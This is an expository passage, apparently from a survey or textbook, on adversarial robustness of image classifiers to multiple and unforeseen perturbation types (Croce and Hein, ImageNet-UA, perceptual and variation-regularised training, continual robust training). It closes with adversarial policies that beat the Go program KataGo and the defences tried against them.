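The usual L2 limit of 0.5 satisfies this condition. Neural networks are not linear, but Croce and Hein expected the result to hold approximately. To test this, they trained networks with several pairs of L∞ and L1 limits that had the same product, ranging from 16/255 and 6 to 4/255 and 24. The networks resisted L2 attacks about equally well, as expected from the linear argument.

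Their method uses either an L1 or an L∞ attack for each batch of images, more often choosing whichever currently fools the network more. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took 160 seconds, compared with 151 for L∞ training alone and 466 for the worst-attack rule. When used to train from scratch, the method reached a union accuracy of 42.4%, slightly below the 44.0% of the worst-attack rule.

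Adapting a network took so little computation that it was practical even for very large networks that other researchers had already trained against one norm. Three passes through the data were enough to adapt the largest L∞-trained network. The table gives its percentage accuracy on 1,000 test images, with the usual limits on perturbation size.

| Training | L∞ | L2 | L1 | all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
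| L∞ only | 65.6 | 66.9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| L∞, then L1 only | 33.9 | 74.7 | 70.2 | at most 33.9 |
| L∞, then both L1 and L∞ | 54.3 | 78.2 | 58.3 | 51.2 |

The extra training raised union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2% but lowered L∞ accuracy by 11.3 points. L2 accuracy rose by 11.3 points, although the extra training contained no L2 attacks. Training on L1 alone roughly halved L∞ accuracy (middle row), which shows that the two norms conflict. Networks of the same design trained separately for each norm scored at least 65.6% on their own norm, so the single network's 51.2% against all three was still about 14 points below what it could reach if the norms did not conflict.

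Croce and Hein also produced the first ImageNet classifier with reported robustness to all three norms. One pass of extra training raised the union accuracy of an L∞-trained network from 2.7% to 26.7%, with perturbations limited to 4/255 in L∞, 2 in L2 and 255 in L1.

### The best results on the union

Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, confirmed that leaving out L2 attacks works only when the L2 limit is small enough. With an L2 limit of 1.5, well above 0.61, a network trained from scratch with Croce and Hein's method had 25.5% union accuracy, compared with 35.6% for one trained with the worst-attack rule.

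Jiang and Singh's own method is meant to keep a network robust to L∞ attacks while it learns to resist L1 attacks. It adds a penalty that pulls the network's output under the L1 attack towards its output under the L∞ attack, for each image the network classifies correctly under the L∞ attack. On the same large network as in the table above, this gave a union accuracy of 53.3%, compared with 51.6% for Croce and Hein's method on the full test set. On ImageNet, it gave 29.1%, compared with 23.4%.

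The 53.3% still appears to be the highest union accuracy for CIFAR-10 at the usual limits. *S2O* (2026) adds a new term to Jiang and Singh's training and reports record union accuracy, but its two tests used other limits, with L∞ at 2/255 in one and L2 at 1.5 in the other. The record for L∞ attacks alone is 75.28%. Norm conflict explains only part of the gap between 53.3% and 75.28%, because Jiang and Singh started from a network published in 2020, and L∞ training has improved since. Applying their method to a newer network would probably raise the union accuracy.

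A network can also use different weights against different kinds of change. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives some layers several alternative sets of weights, called experts, which suit different norms. A small added component, the router, chooses one expert for each input. An attacker can try to change the image so that the router picks an expert that is weak against that attack, so Zhang and Wang exclude candidate experts that do badly under any of the norms. The method's union accuracy was 2.37 points higher than that of the best earlier method they tested on CIFAR-100, and 2.13 points higher on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

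### Attackers who mix the listed changes

Union accuracy measures robustness to an attacker who picks one kind of change for each image. Tramèr and Boneh also tested an attacker who combines two, for example by using 40% of the L∞ limit and 60% of the L1 limit. Combining changes doesn't help against a linear classifier, because the mixture shifts the classifier's output by 40% of the full L∞ shift plus 60% of the full L1 shift, which cannot exceed the larger of the two full shifts. It also helped little against their CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy fell from 61.1% to 58.0%.

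Mixing L∞ changes with small rotations and shifts of the image, which no Lp limit describes, lowered accuracy more. Tramèr and Boneh had trained networks on both kinds of change with the worst-attack rule. Accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on photographs and from 83.8% to 62.6% on digits, even though the attacker used only part of the limit used in training for each kind of change.

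## Testing image classifiers on kinds of attack they were not trained on

Training on several kinds of attack protects an image classifier against those kinds, but developers cannot list every kind in advance. Online advertisers, for example, alter the pixels of their advertisements to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ones. The ImageNet-UA benchmark tests classifiers on attacks that their developers are not allowed to use in training. L∞ adversarial training raises a standard network's accuracy on this benchmark from 1.6% to only 10.0%. The trained network's accuracy is 38.9% against L∞ attacks, the kind it was trained on.

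Daniel Kang and colleagues published the first version of the benchmark in 2019, with six test attacks. The current version, by Kaufmann and colleagues, tests classifiers on eight attacks chosen from a collection of nineteen.

### Attacks that search over hidden variables

An L∞ attack changes pixel values directly. Each ImageNet-UA attack instead changes a list of hidden variables $\delta$, which a fixed function $A$ uses to redraw the image $x$:

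$$x'=A(x,\delta),\qquad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon.$$

The limit applies to the hidden variables, measured in either the L∞ or the L2 norm. The table describes what these variables control in each of the eight attacks.

| Attack | What the hidden variables control |
|---|---|
| Wood | the shape of concentric rings, like the grain of wood, laid over the image |
| Snow | the brightness of each snowflake |
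| JPEG | the numbers with which JPEG compression encodes small patches of the image |
| Elastic | how far each point of the image moves |
| Glitch | how far the colours shift sideways within horizontal bars |
| Kaleidoscope | the colour of polygons laid over the image and the lightness of their borders |
| Pixel | how coarse the image looks in each of its blocks |
| Gabor | the values that generate a pattern of striped noise |

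The attacker searches these variables with PGD, starting from random values and taking 80 to 100 steps on ImageNet photographs. Each step follows the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$ instead of the pixels, which the attacker can compute because $A$ is differentiable. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\delta L=\Big(\frac{\partial A}{\partial\delta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{x'}L.$$

The second factor is the pixel gradient that an ordinary attack would use. The first factor converts that gradient into a direction in which to change the snowflakes or the wood grain.

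A small change in the hidden variables can cause a large change in pixel values. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the values 0.2 and 0.8, and the Elastic attack shifts the image by a quarter of a pixel. The first pixel then takes a value a quarter of the way between them, which is 0.35. This change of 0.15, or about 38/255, is nearly five times the usual L∞ limit of 8/255, although a person would hardly notice the shift.

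The search for damaging settings lowers accuracy much more than the snow or wood grain itself. A standard ResNet-50, a widely used image network, kept 55.2% accuracy on average when the hidden variables were random, but only 1.6% when they were optimised. Adversarially trained versions of the network did worse than the standard one against the random variables, at 40.6% after L∞ training and 43.2% after L2 training, but better against the optimised ones. Developers who tested only on random snow and wood grain would conclude that adversarial training had done harm. Even trying 1,000 random settings for each image left 74.1% accuracy in one comparison by Kaufmann and colleagues, while searching with the gradient left 7.2%.

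### The rules and the score

Defenders may not use the eight test attacks in any way when building a classifier. They may train on anything else and tune their settings on the other eleven attacks in the collection. They must also let the attacker compute gradients, which rules out defences that work by masking them.

The score, UA2 (unforeseen adversarial accuracy), is the average of the classifier's accuracies under the eight attacks:

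$$\text{UA2}=\frac18\sum_{A}\text{Acc}(A,\epsilon_A,f).$$

Each attack has its own limit $\epsilon_A$, and the reported scores use the middle of three strengths. To check that the attacked images still showed their original subject, Kaufmann and colleagues asked people to choose the right label from a list. Participants chose correctly for 91.2% of the attacked images and 95.4% of the unaltered ones. They were least accurate on images altered by the Glitch attack, at 80.2%.

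UA2 is an average, so a classifier can score fairly well and still fail completely against one of the eight attacks. It is also more lenient than union accuracy.

### How far Lp training carries over

The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet for six networks. The L∞ column is for a PGD attack with a limit of 4/255.

| Network | Adversarial training | Unaltered | L∞ | UA2 | JPEG | Wood | Snow | Kaleidoscope |
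|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 | L∞, 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 23.9 | 15.6 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50 | L2, 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 39.7 | 19.4 | 15.4 | 0.3 |
| ViT-base | L∞, 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 52.6 | 47.2 | 27.1 | 8.1 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | none | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 34.4 | 4.0 | 16.1 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | none | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.3 | 39.7 | 14.2 | 46.2 |

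Among the new attacks, L∞ training gave ResNet-50 some resistance to Wood and Snow but almost none to Kaleidoscope or Gabor. Accuracy under the Gabor attack rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%. The training also lowered clean accuracy by 21.6 points.

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline because it gave ResNet-50 a UA2 of 13.9%. Its advantage over L∞ training comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the L∞-trained network averages 10.4% and the L2-trained network 10.2%. On the small CIFAR-10 photographs, L2 training scored 45.8% and L∞ training 41.5%, but the lead disappeared when they trained on a thousand times as many generated images (51.2% for L2, 51.5% for L∞). The choice of norm therefore seems to matter less than the recommendation implies.

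Training on stronger versions of one attack can also reduce resistance to others. In the 2019 version, Kang and colleagues tested networks on 100 ImageNet classes and scored them relative to networks trained on each test attack. As the L∞ limit in training rose from 4/255 to 16/255, the score against L∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the average score against six unforeseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5. At a limit of 32/255, that average fell to 31.8.

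### Scores without adversarial training

ConvNeXt-V2-large and DINOv2 had no adversarial training, yet both scored higher on UA2 than the adversarially trained ResNet-50s. DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled images, has the highest score in the table. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that general progress in computer vision has partly improved robustness to unforeseen attacks but has done little for robustness to Lp attacks.

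The evidence is better for ConvNeXt than for DINOv2. ConvNeXt-V2 differs from ConvNeXt-V1 mainly in its pretraining on unlabelled images and its new normalisation layer. At 198 million weights, V2 scores 19.1% to V1's 10.6%, and V2 also scores higher at two smaller sizes. PGD reduces ConvNeXt-V2-large to 0.0% under both L∞ and JPEG attacks, so its gradients are evidently useful to an attacker. Its 34.4% under the Wood attack is therefore unlikely to come from gradient masking.

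DINOv2 shows signs of masking. Its accuracy under an L∞ PGD attack fell only from 16.7% to 14.4% as the attacker's limit rose from 2/255 to 8/255, when it should have fallen much further. When Kaufmann and colleagues used two attacks from AutoAttack instead, accuracy fell to 0.0% at every limit. The same two attacks lowered the L∞-trained ResNet-50's accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8% at 4/255. The UA2 scores were all measured using PGD, and Kaufmann and colleagues did not repeat the eight attacks on DINOv2 with a better search. DINOv2's UA2 score of 27.7% may therefore be too high, and the L∞-trained ViT-base, at 25.8%, may be the more robust of the two.

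ViT-base also scored more than twice as high as ResNet-50 after L∞ training, with a smaller training limit. A better network and adversarial training seem to help when used together. The newest networks in the table date from 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about current image models.

Adversarial training can also be combined with data augmentation, which randomly alters training images. The augmentation method PixMix blends them with fractals and other intricate patterns. On CIFAR-10, adding PixMix to L∞ training raised UA2 from 37.3% to 45.1% at 4/255 and from 41.4% to 47.4% at 8/255. Clean accuracy also rose by two to three points. PixMix without adversarial training reached a UA2 of only 15.0%, though on a smaller network.

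### Training on changes that people cannot see

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to replace the list of attacks with one broad category, every change too small for a person to notice. They could not ask a person about each training image, so they measured visibility with LPIPS, a distance that compares how a neural network responds to two images. To compute it, they run both images through a network, rescale the responses in every layer so that no layer dominates, and collect them in one long list $\phi(x)$. The distance is

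$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2.$$

Moving a picture by a quarter of a pixel changes many pixel values but hardly affects the shapes and textures the network responds to, so the LPIPS distance stays small. In one study, LPIPS agreed well with paid online raters' judgements of how visible seven kinds of attack were.

An attack within an LPIPS limit is harder to compute than an L∞ attack, because no simple clipping operation brings an image back inside the limit. The strongest attack that Laidlaw and colleagues developed therefore replaces the hard limit with a penalty. It maximises

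$$\mathcal{L}(f(x'),y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;d(x',x)-\epsilon\big).$$

The first term rewards a wrong label. The second is zero while the change stays within the limit and grows once the change exceeds it. The attack adjusts $\lambda$ until it finds a misclassified image within the limit. Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of this attack in its inner loop.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the resulting network on 100 ImageNet classes against five kinds of attack they had not used in training: L∞, L2 and JPEG attacks, a spatial attack called StAdv that moves pixels slightly, and an attack that changes colours. The network classified 32.5% of images correctly under all five, compared with 12.3% for a network trained on L2 attacks and 0.5% for one trained on L∞ attacks.

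Those five attacks mostly make changes that are hard to see, so the perceptual limit covers much of what they do. ImageNet-UA is a harder test because its attacks add plainly visible changes, such as polygons and wood grain. On 100 ImageNet classes, perceptual training reached a UA2 of 26.2%, slightly above the 25.0% of L2 training. The perceptual attack itself still reduced the most robust classifier that Laidlaw and colleagues studied to 2.4% accuracy.

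### A definition of an unforeseen attacker

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) formally defined the problem in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. The defender trains against a source threat model $S$, and the attacker uses a target threat model $T$. If $S$ includes every change that $T$ allows, the attacker is foreseen, and the worst loss under $T$ cannot exceed the worst loss under $S$. The attacker is unforeseen if $T$ includes all of $S$ and allows other changes too. Dai and colleagues point out that in the usual tests of perceptual training, the attack used in training is the strongest of those tested, so by this standard they do not test the model against a stronger attacker.

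Let $L_S(f)$ and $L_T(f)$ be the average worst-case losses of classifier $f$ under the two threat models, and let $\hat L_S(f)$ be the loss that the defender measures on the training images. The amount by which the defender underestimates the real loss has two parts:

$$L_T(f)-\hat L_S(f)=\big[L_T(f)-L_S(f)\big]+\big[L_S(f)-\hat L_S(f)\big].$$

The first bracket marks the drop in performance from predicting the wrong attack. The second marks overfitting to the training images, which occurs even when the defender predicts the attack perfectly.

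### A bound on the cost of the wrong prediction

Dai and colleagues treat the classifier as two stages. The first stage, $h$, turns the image into a list of features, and the second, $g$, turns the features into class scores. They prove that

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T),\qquad V(h,T)=\mathbb{E}\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2.$$

$\rho$ is the highest rate at which the loss can change with the class scores, and $\sigma$ is the highest rate at which the scores can change with the features. The variation $V(h,T)$ is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of an image, averaged over images.

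The proof starts with the worst version of an image under $S$ and the worst under $T$. Both are in $T$, because $T$ contains $S$, so their features differ by at most the largest distance within $T$. Their class scores differ by at most $\sigma$ times that distance, and their losses by at most $\rho\sigma$ times it. Averaging over all images gives the bound.

Suppose the defender trains the linear cat-and-dog classifier from the earlier examples against L∞ changes of 4/255, and the attacker uses 8/255. The only feature is the score, so $\sigma=1$. For the logistic loss, a standard choice with two classes, $\rho$ is also 1. The attacker can move the score by 0.96 up or down, so the variation is about 1.93, and the average loss can rise by at most that amount. For a cat picture with a score of 0.5, the actual worst-case loss rises from 0.68 to 0.95. The guarantee is correct, but it is about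 seven times larger than the actual increase for this picture.

The defender cannot compute $V(h,T)$ without knowing $T$. Dai and colleagues therefore look for an expansion function $s$, which converts variation under the source into a limit on variation under the target:

$$V(h,T)\le s\big(V(h,S)\big).$$

In the linear example, doubling the attacker's limit doubles the variation, so $s(v)=2v$. Any such function $s$ must increase with $v$ and approach zero as $v$ does. If one exists, the defender can tighten the bound by reducing $V(h,S)$, even without knowing $s$ or $T$.

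### Variation regularisation

Variation regularisation does this by adding a penalty to adversarial training. For every image, the program minimises

$$\max_{x'\in S(x)}\ell(f(x'),y)\;+\;\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2.$$

The first term is the usual adversarial loss. The second uses PGD to search for the two allowed versions of the image whose features are furthest apart, and training pulls those features together.

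Dai and colleagues trained a small CIFAR-10 network against L∞ changes of 8/255, then tested it against that attack, larger L∞ changes, L2 changes, StAdv and colour changes. The penalty raised the share of images classified correctly under all of these attacks from 2.5% to 12.6%. For a network trained against L2 changes, it raised that share from 0.3% to 11.8%, and accuracy under StAdv alone from 0.8% to 34.4%. Accuracy under the attacks used in training stayed about the same or improved slightly. Clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 72.9% for the L∞ network and from 88.5% to 85.2% for the L2 network.

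The penalty also works with perceptual training. With a small perceptual limit, it raised accuracy under four kinds of attack on CIFAR-10 from 2.1% to 24.9%, and clean accuracy fell by only 1.5 points to 85.1%. Doubling the perceptual limit without the penalty gave 27.8%, but clean accuracy was then 71.6%. On 100 ImageNet classes, Kaufmann and colleagues measured the following percentages for ResNet-50s:

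| Training | Unaltered images | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7 | 3.2 |
| L∞ | 79.7 | 17.5 |
| L2 | 71.6 | 25.0 |
| Perceptual | 75.0 | 26.2 |
| Perceptual with variation penalty | 69.4 | 29.5 |

### What the bound cannot promise

The bound limits only how much the loss rises from the source attack to a new one, and the loss under the source attack may already be high. A network that gives the same output for every image has zero variation, and its loss does not rise under a new attack, but it is useless. The penalty favors features that barely respond to the image, which may be why it lowers accuracy on clean images. Dai and colleagues suggest that the smoother decision boundary keeps the network from fitting some inputs.

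The bound is also loose, as the linear example shows, and may be a poor guide to the actual loss. A more serious problem is that the expansion function may not exist. The simplest case is a network trained only on unaltered images. Its source threat model contains only one version of each image, so the source variation is zero for every network, however far an attack could move the features.

Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists for linear features when an attacker who could make changes in one Lp norm can also make them in another, provided that the features do not respond enormously more to some directions than to others. They have no such proof for neural networks, but they measured source and target variation at 315 points during the training of small CIFAR-10 networks, using only L∞ and L2 changes. A straight line with a modest slope lay above all the measurements.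 No comparable proof or measurement connects L∞ changes to snow or coloured polygons, and a defender cannot check whether the relationship holds for an attack that nobody has invented yet.

### The worst of 180 attacks

Averages such as UA2 do not show which attacks a network handles worst. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, including Lp changes, colour changes, small distortions of shape, JPEG attacks and perceptual attacks. No network had been trained on all nine kinds.

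The leaderboard compares every network with a specialist trained on the attack in question:

$$\text{ratio}=100\times\frac{\text{accuracy of the network under the attack}}{\text{accuracy of the specialist under the attack}}.$$

A network that scores 30% where the specialist scores 50% has a ratio of 60. The best average ratio over all 180 attacks was 67.76, achieved by a network trained on L∞, L2 and L1 attacks with extra data. So training on known attacks carries over to other attacks to a fair extent on average.

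When each network was judged by its worst attack instead, the highest ratio was 3.30, from a network that combined perceptual training with variation regularisation. Perceptual training alone came second with 3.04. These ratios are percentages of the specialist's accuracy, which cannot exceed 100%, so the top network's own accuracy under its worst attack was at most 3.3%, well below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. These figures are from 2023.

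More data and larger networks produced most of the progress on L∞ attacks, but they did not solve the problem of unforeseen attacks. In experiments with perceptual training, *MultiRobustBench* reports that adding a million generated images raised the average ratio but left the worst-case ratio about the same. Smaller networks generally did better than larger ones on both ratios. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst case, because the networks became less resistant to elastic distortions. Attacks that move pixels around were the hardest overall, and the best ratio among the 16 networks on elastic attacks was 38.48.

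### Updating the network after a new attack

In *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024), Dai, Xiang and colleagues concluded from the leaderboard that one fixed network is unlikely to resist every present and future kind of attack, so a defence should include a way to update the network quickly when a new kind appears. They call a defence resilient if it keeps its accuracy on unaltered images and known attacks, has some resistance to a new attack from the start, and recovers within a set time.

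In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tested this on CIFAR-10. The defender first knows only about L2 attacks, then learns of StAdv, L∞ and colour-changing attacks one at a time. After each discovery, the defender trains the existing network for ten more passes through the data.

The simplest update is to train on the newest attack alone, but this makes the network less robust to earlier ones. After the StAdv update, accuracy under L2 attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. After the L∞ update, accuracy under StAdv fell from 54.5% to 11.2%. Including the older attacks in every update prevents most of this loss but requires more computation. With the worst-attack rule, training time grows with every attack added. It stays nearly constant with Croce and Hein's method, which draws one known attack at random for each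 batch.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues combined the random draw with a penalty on the distance between an image's class scores before and after it is attacked. The penalty resembles variation regularisation, but its bound holds even when the new attack does not include the old one. The table gives accuracies as percentages and training times in hours.

| Training | L2 | StAdv | L∞ | Colour | All four | Last update | Total |
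|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 only, no updates | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 | 1.2 | – | 8.7 |
| L2 only, with penalty, no updates | 69.8 | 48.2 | 34.0 | 65.5 | 31.3 | – | 17.2 |
| Three updates, newest attack only | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 16.1 |
| Three updates, worst known attack | 66.2 | 57.5 | 37.8 | 69.3 | 36.0 | 8.5 | 26.8 |
| Three updates, random draw with penalty | 68.1 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 72.4 | 34.9 | 3.4 | 26.9 |

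With the penalty, the network trained only on L2 attacks already classified 31.3% of images correctly under all four attacks, and three rounds of updates added less than four percentage points. An attacker who discovered StAdv first would have reduced the accuracy of the ordinary L2-trained network to 2.1% until its developers finished the update, but that of the penalised network only to 48.2%.

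Updating on the worst known attack without the penalty gave a slightly better final result against all four attacks than updating with it, in the same total time. The penalty's advantage is that it makes each update faster, with the last one taking 3.4 hours instead of 8.5. Training a network from scratch on the worst of the four attacks gave 37.4% but took 61 hours. On CIFAR-100 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, training from scratch beat the updates more clearly.

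The gains shrink as the list of attacks grows. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues also tested L2-trained networks, using a weaker penalty and no updates, on those four attacks and the eight from ImageNet-UA. Average accuracy rose from 44.3% to 48.9%, but the share of images classified correctly under all twelve attacks went only from 0.1% to 5.9%.

These experiments also make the defender's task easier than it would be in practice. Once an attack appears, the defender receives its exact formula and can run it on any training image. Under Dai, Xiang and colleagues' definition of resilience, the defender has only the altered images the attacker has already submitted, and must work out from them what kind of change to train on.

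### Choosing which attack to train on

A defender who keeps adding attacks to training eventually has too many to run on every image. In *Calibrated Adversarial Sampling*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) proposed choosing one attack for each training step. They treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which of several slot machines to play while still learning what each one pays.

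The payoff $R_v$ of attack $v$ has two parts. One is how fast the network's loss under that attack has been falling, and the other is whether losses under the other attacks fell or rose in the periods when the program was using it. The program then gives each attack the score

$$e^{\alpha R_v}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{N_v}},$$

where $N$ is the number of steps so far, $N_v$ is the number that used attack $v$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the payoff counts. It draws the next attack with a probability in proportion to this score, multiplied by a weight for the attack's importance. The second term favours attacks that the program has rarely tried. After 1,000 steps it is 1.18 for an attack used 10 times and 0.37 for one used 100 times.

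*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, a revised version from November 2026, tests networks only on attacks they were trained on. These 21 attacks include most of those in ImageNet-UA. The paper's original title included the phrase "Generalization Against Unforeseen Attacks", which the revised title drops.

On CIFAR-10, the method raised weighted average accuracy from 33.5% to 51.8%. Choosing attacks at random with fixed probabilities gave 51.4%, a difference no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The method had a clearer advantage on photographs of house numbers, where it reached 57.8% and random choice reached 55.9%. Running all 21 attacks at every step gave slightly higher accuracy on CIFAR-10, 52.1%, but took about 20 times as long.

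Wang and colleagues also found that robustness to one kind of attack carries over unevenly to others. They took a network trained on L∞ attacks, trained it briefly on one attack at a time, and measured the effect on its resistance to the others. Training on Lp attacks improved resistance to most of the other kinds, such as snow and blur, but training on those kinds usually reduced resistance to Lp attacks. The total loss in resistance across all the pairs of attacks they measured was larger than the total gain.

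## A superhuman Go program retrained against a known attack

KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human. In 2022 researchers trained a much weaker program that beat it in 97% of games by exploiting a single weakness. KataGo's developer then added this attack to its training, and the weaker program almost stopped winning. But attacking programs retrained against the improved KataGo won most of their games again, mainly with variations on the same trick.

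### How KataGo plays

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore a tree of possible continuations, adding about one position at a time. Each addition is called a visit, and more visits make KataGo stronger. With its December 2023 network, 64 visits per move were enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

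KataGo learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts the network to give higher probabilities to the moves that the search preferred and to bring its estimate of the chance of winning closer to the actual result.

### Training a weak player to beat a strong one

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training, it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the weights or compute gradients.

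Like KataGo, the attacker combined a network with tree search, but it learned only from its own moves so that it would not learn to imitate KataGo. When its search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply. An untrained attacker would lose every game against the full program, so training started with early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time the attacker's win rate passed a threshold, training moved on to a stronger version, and later to a KataGo that searched more.

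Training the first attacker took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics card), about 0.1% of what KataGo's training took. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search. It did this by getting the network to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

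The researchers repeated the attack on the patched program and found a more serious weakness. Training the second attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, between 10% and 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, depending on the estimate. The table shows this attacker's results against the strongest KataGo network of the time, without the patch.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
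| no search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The attacker used only 600 visits. At 10 million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five positions tested from games it had lost at a million visits.

### The ring

To win, the attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround them, so that KataGo's stones join up in a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. An amateur would see the danger and capture the small group first. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. Wang and colleagues call this the cyclic attack.

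The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it otherwise plays badly. On a public Go server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice level, and a novice on the research team beat it.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several other leading Go programs.

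### Measuring robustness by the attacker's cost

Researchers measure robust accuracy over a limited set of perturbations, but Go has no such set because players can make any legal move. A program's result against the worst-case opponent is also uninformative, since a perfect player would beat any program that makes mistakes.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, therefore measure how much computation an attacker needs. For a program $\pi$, their definition comes to

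$$C_p(\pi)=\min_{\pi'}\big\{\text{compute to train }\pi' \;:\; \Pr(\pi'\text{ beats }\pi)\ge 1-p\big\},$$

where $\pi'$ may use no more computation per move than $\pi$. Repeating KataGo's own training would produce an equal that wins half the games, so for the 2022 network $C_{0.5}$ is at most about 21,700 GPU-days. The cyclic attacker showed that at 4,096 visits even $C_{0.03}$ is at most 2,223. As with robust accuracy, these are only bounds, and a better attack can lower them.

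A program fails a second standard if an ordinary skilled human player, taking over at well-chosen moments and without hindsight, would consistently turn its losses into wins. None of the three defences Tseng and colleagues tested met this standard, because an amateur can avoid the fatal mistakes almost every time.

The table summarises the three defences. The last column gives only the new attacker's training after its developers copied an earlier attacker.

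| Defence | Earlier attacker's win rate | New attacker's win rate at 65,536 visits | Defender's training, GPU-days | New attacker's training, GPU-days | Of which new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions | 3% at 4,096 visits | 56% | 41,511 | 3,671 | 293 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | about 3% at 300 visits | 42% | 28,296 | 7,337 | 1,005 |
| Transformer network | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% | 563 | 2,632 | 409 |

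### Training on hand-built positions

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other versions of the attack. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo playing with 32 visits per move.

Researchers then trained the attacker further against the improved networks. They did this three times, and each new attacker again won by capturing a ring.

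| KataGo network | Extra training for the attacker, GPU-days | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

Between the second and third attacks, Wu added positions from the second attacker's games to the training. That attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. The third attacker defeated the new network by making a larger, oblong ring. Pelrine copied this version by hand and beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

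Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. It leads KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, as if it could then capture one back. The rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that capture, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost survives. This "gift" attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply above about 1,000 visits. After Wu also added positions from this attack to the training, it won none of 200 games.

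### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

The second defence applied the min-max idea of PGD training to whole games. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against the updated KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.

After each round of training, KataGo won over 95% of games against the attacker it had just trained on, given enough search, and it also beat the earlier ones. But the ninth attacker still won 59% of games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All nine attackers used a ring, but they varied its size, its position, and the shape of the stones inside. A person who knows how to beat one version can almost certainly beat the others, whereas KataGo had to learn each one separately.

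A real attacker would not have seen the intermediate networks, so the researchers also trained two attackers against the final network alone. At 512 visits, one won 81% of games after training with 5% as much compute as the defender, and the other won 91% with 9% as much. At 4,096 visits, they won only 4% and 5%.

The retraining made KataGo somewhat weaker at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits each, the unprotected 2022 network beat the final one in 66% of games, though both were still far above human level.

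### A different kind of network

The cyclic attack works on several Go programs. All of those with published designs use convolutional networks, whose layers combine information from neighbouring points. Wu suggested that such a network might learn to judge a group's safety by a local rule that fails on large rings. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so it might not have this problem.

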